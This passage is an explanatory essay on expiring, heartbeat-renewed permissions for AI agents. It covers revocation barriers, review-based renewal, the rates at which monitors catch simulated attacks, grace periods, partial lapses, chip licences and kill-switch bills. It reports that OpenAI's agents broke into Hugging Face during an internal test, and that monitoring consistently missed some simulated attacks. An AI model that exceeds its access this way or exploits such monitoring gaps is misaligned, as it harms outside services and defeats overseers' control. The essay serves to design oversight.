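Every resource that matters also has to check the heartbeat when an action takes effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, while a job already in another company's queue still goes through. In their tests, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the original authority stopped such a job. It failed only when the service that carried it out had also installed a barrier against the old authority. If a service can't show that it has installed the barrier, their protocol reports the result as "indeterminate", so that nobody mistakes a missing confirmation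 for a successful stop.

If the refund agent has scheduled a payment for tomorrow and its permission expires before then, the bank will still make the payment unless it checks the permission again tomorrow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no later check can recall information that has already reached its recipient.

### The decision to renew

Deochake states that the scheme "does not detect misalignment". Someone or something else has to notice the problem and stop the parent, and the time this takes adds to the 40 seconds.

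Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when OpenAI's monitor flags one of the company's own agents, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If they take the full 30 minutes, a misbehaving agent whose tokens last an hour could stay active for up to 90 minutes after the alert. Tokens that last 40 seconds would cut that to about 31 minutes. Shortening their lifetime further, to 5 seconds, would save only another 35 seconds, so a faster investigation would then help much more.

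Without an alert, nothing stops the agent. A loop that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day, far too many for a person to approve, so renewal is automatic by default. Each heartbeat shows that nobody has stopped the parent. This is equally true whether the agent is healthy or misbehaving unnoticed, so a heartbeat is no evidence of which it is (the likelihood ratio is 1).

Let's Encrypt automates certificate renewal on a large scale. Its certificates link a key to a domain and contain no information about whether the site is safe (Aas, 2015, *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*). A thief who has the key but doesn't control the domain can't renew the certificate, but the owner of a phishing site can renew it every six days for as long as the site exists. Let's Encrypt used to check domains against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but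 stopped in January 2019. Aas argued that issuers see too little of a site's content to police it. A program that signs heartbeats also has too little information to police an agent's work, unless it receives the results of reviews and outside measurements.

Suppose the company lets the loop run only while the agent passes regular reviews. If the reviews are *τ* apart and each has an independent probability *c* of catching misbehaviour, then misbehaviour that starts at a random time continues for an average of

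$$\tau\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

before a review catches it, and then for up to 40 seconds more.

| Condition for renewal | Average time until a review catches the agent |
|---|---|
| None (automatic renewal) | No limit |
| Hourly review that catches 5% | 19.5 hours |
| Hourly review that catches 50% | 1.5 hours |
| Review every ten minutes that catches 50% | 15 minutes |

The last three rows are too optimistic if a review that misses something once tends to miss it again. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught 8 attacks in all ten trials and 20 in none. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack in each trial, about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. An agent that behaved as in those 20 attacks would have its permission renewed indefinitely,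 however often the company reviewed it.

### False lapses and grace periods

A healthy agent also loses its permission if the heartbeats don't arrive. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 epochs, and when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. An agent normally has to miss four heartbeats in a row to lose access, which should happen about 0.01% of the time, so most of the refusals probably came from agents that missed their first heartbeat and had no earlier one to use. Sending each heartbeat by two routes cut the rate of wrong refusals to 0.01%.

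Outages are a bigger problem because they affect every agent at once. At the default settings, a whole group of healthy agents stops within 40 seconds of its last heartbeat, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Operators can add a grace period of *g* extra intervals, which raises the limit to

$$W \le F + h + \epsilon + g\,h.$$

To keep agents working through any five-minute outage, *g* has to be 27, and the limit rises to 310 seconds. For an hour-long outage, *g* has to be 357, and the limit is 3,610 seconds, slightly worse than an ordinary token.

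Operators will be tempted to lengthen the grace period, because a false lapse stops work that somebody is waiting for, while the harm that a short grace period prevents may go unnoticed. Let's Encrypt has met similar reluctance. Its six-day certificates are optional because many site operators have not automated renewal or are uncomfortable with such a short lifetime, and the default lifetime will fall only from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

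### Partial lapses

A lapse can reduce an agent's permissions without stopping its work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that ties each permission to the evidence that justifies it, and checks that the evidence is still valid and applies to current conditions. For example, if a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market, those results no longer apply when the market becomes volatile, even though the agent hasn't changed. The system might then limit the agent to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only, and expand its permissions again when new evidence arrives. Each change gets a new version number, so a trade that the system approved under version 41 fails if it is still queued when version 42 takes effect. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

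Partial lapses make false alarms less disruptive. In the earlier example of a weak heartbeat, silence raised the probability of misbehaviour to about 4.8%. A full stop is then worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is at least about 20 times the loss from stopping a healthy agent. If a partial lapse prevents half that harm and causes a tenth of that loss, the threshold falls to about four times. Operators who lose less to each false lapse also have less reason to lengthen the grace period.

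An agent can still do damage with the permissions it keeps. A refund agent that may only recommend payments could keep copying customer records if it can still read the whole database. Nobody can take back a copied record, so the company should restrict the agent to the records it needs for each request before worrying about the size of refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that withdrawing an agent's permissions doesn't delete its records.

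OpenAI did something similar with its own research in 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

### Chip licences and shutdown rules

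Permission to use a chip could also expire. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". An expired licence would stop all computation on the chip, including work by an agent whose credentials a service had failed to check. Jobs already waiting on other machines would still run. The licence wouldn't depend on what the chip was computing, so whoever renewed it would need other evidence that the work was acceptable.

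Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but, according to the think tank, need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate, because otherwise an agent could move to chips that need no licence.

Most of the company plans Axios describes are off switches, which work only after a person or system notices a problem. Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" lets an operator block an agent's credentials. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is closer to an expiring permission, because the activity stops unless staff find a reason to let it continue.

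Proposed US law also concentrates on being able to stop a system. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running and cut off its users. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over \$100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least \$500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to \$20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Klaassen and Frazier object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

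In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers after that, but President Trump threatened before the election to veto Democrats' legislation, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began during such a test and involved an unreleased model.
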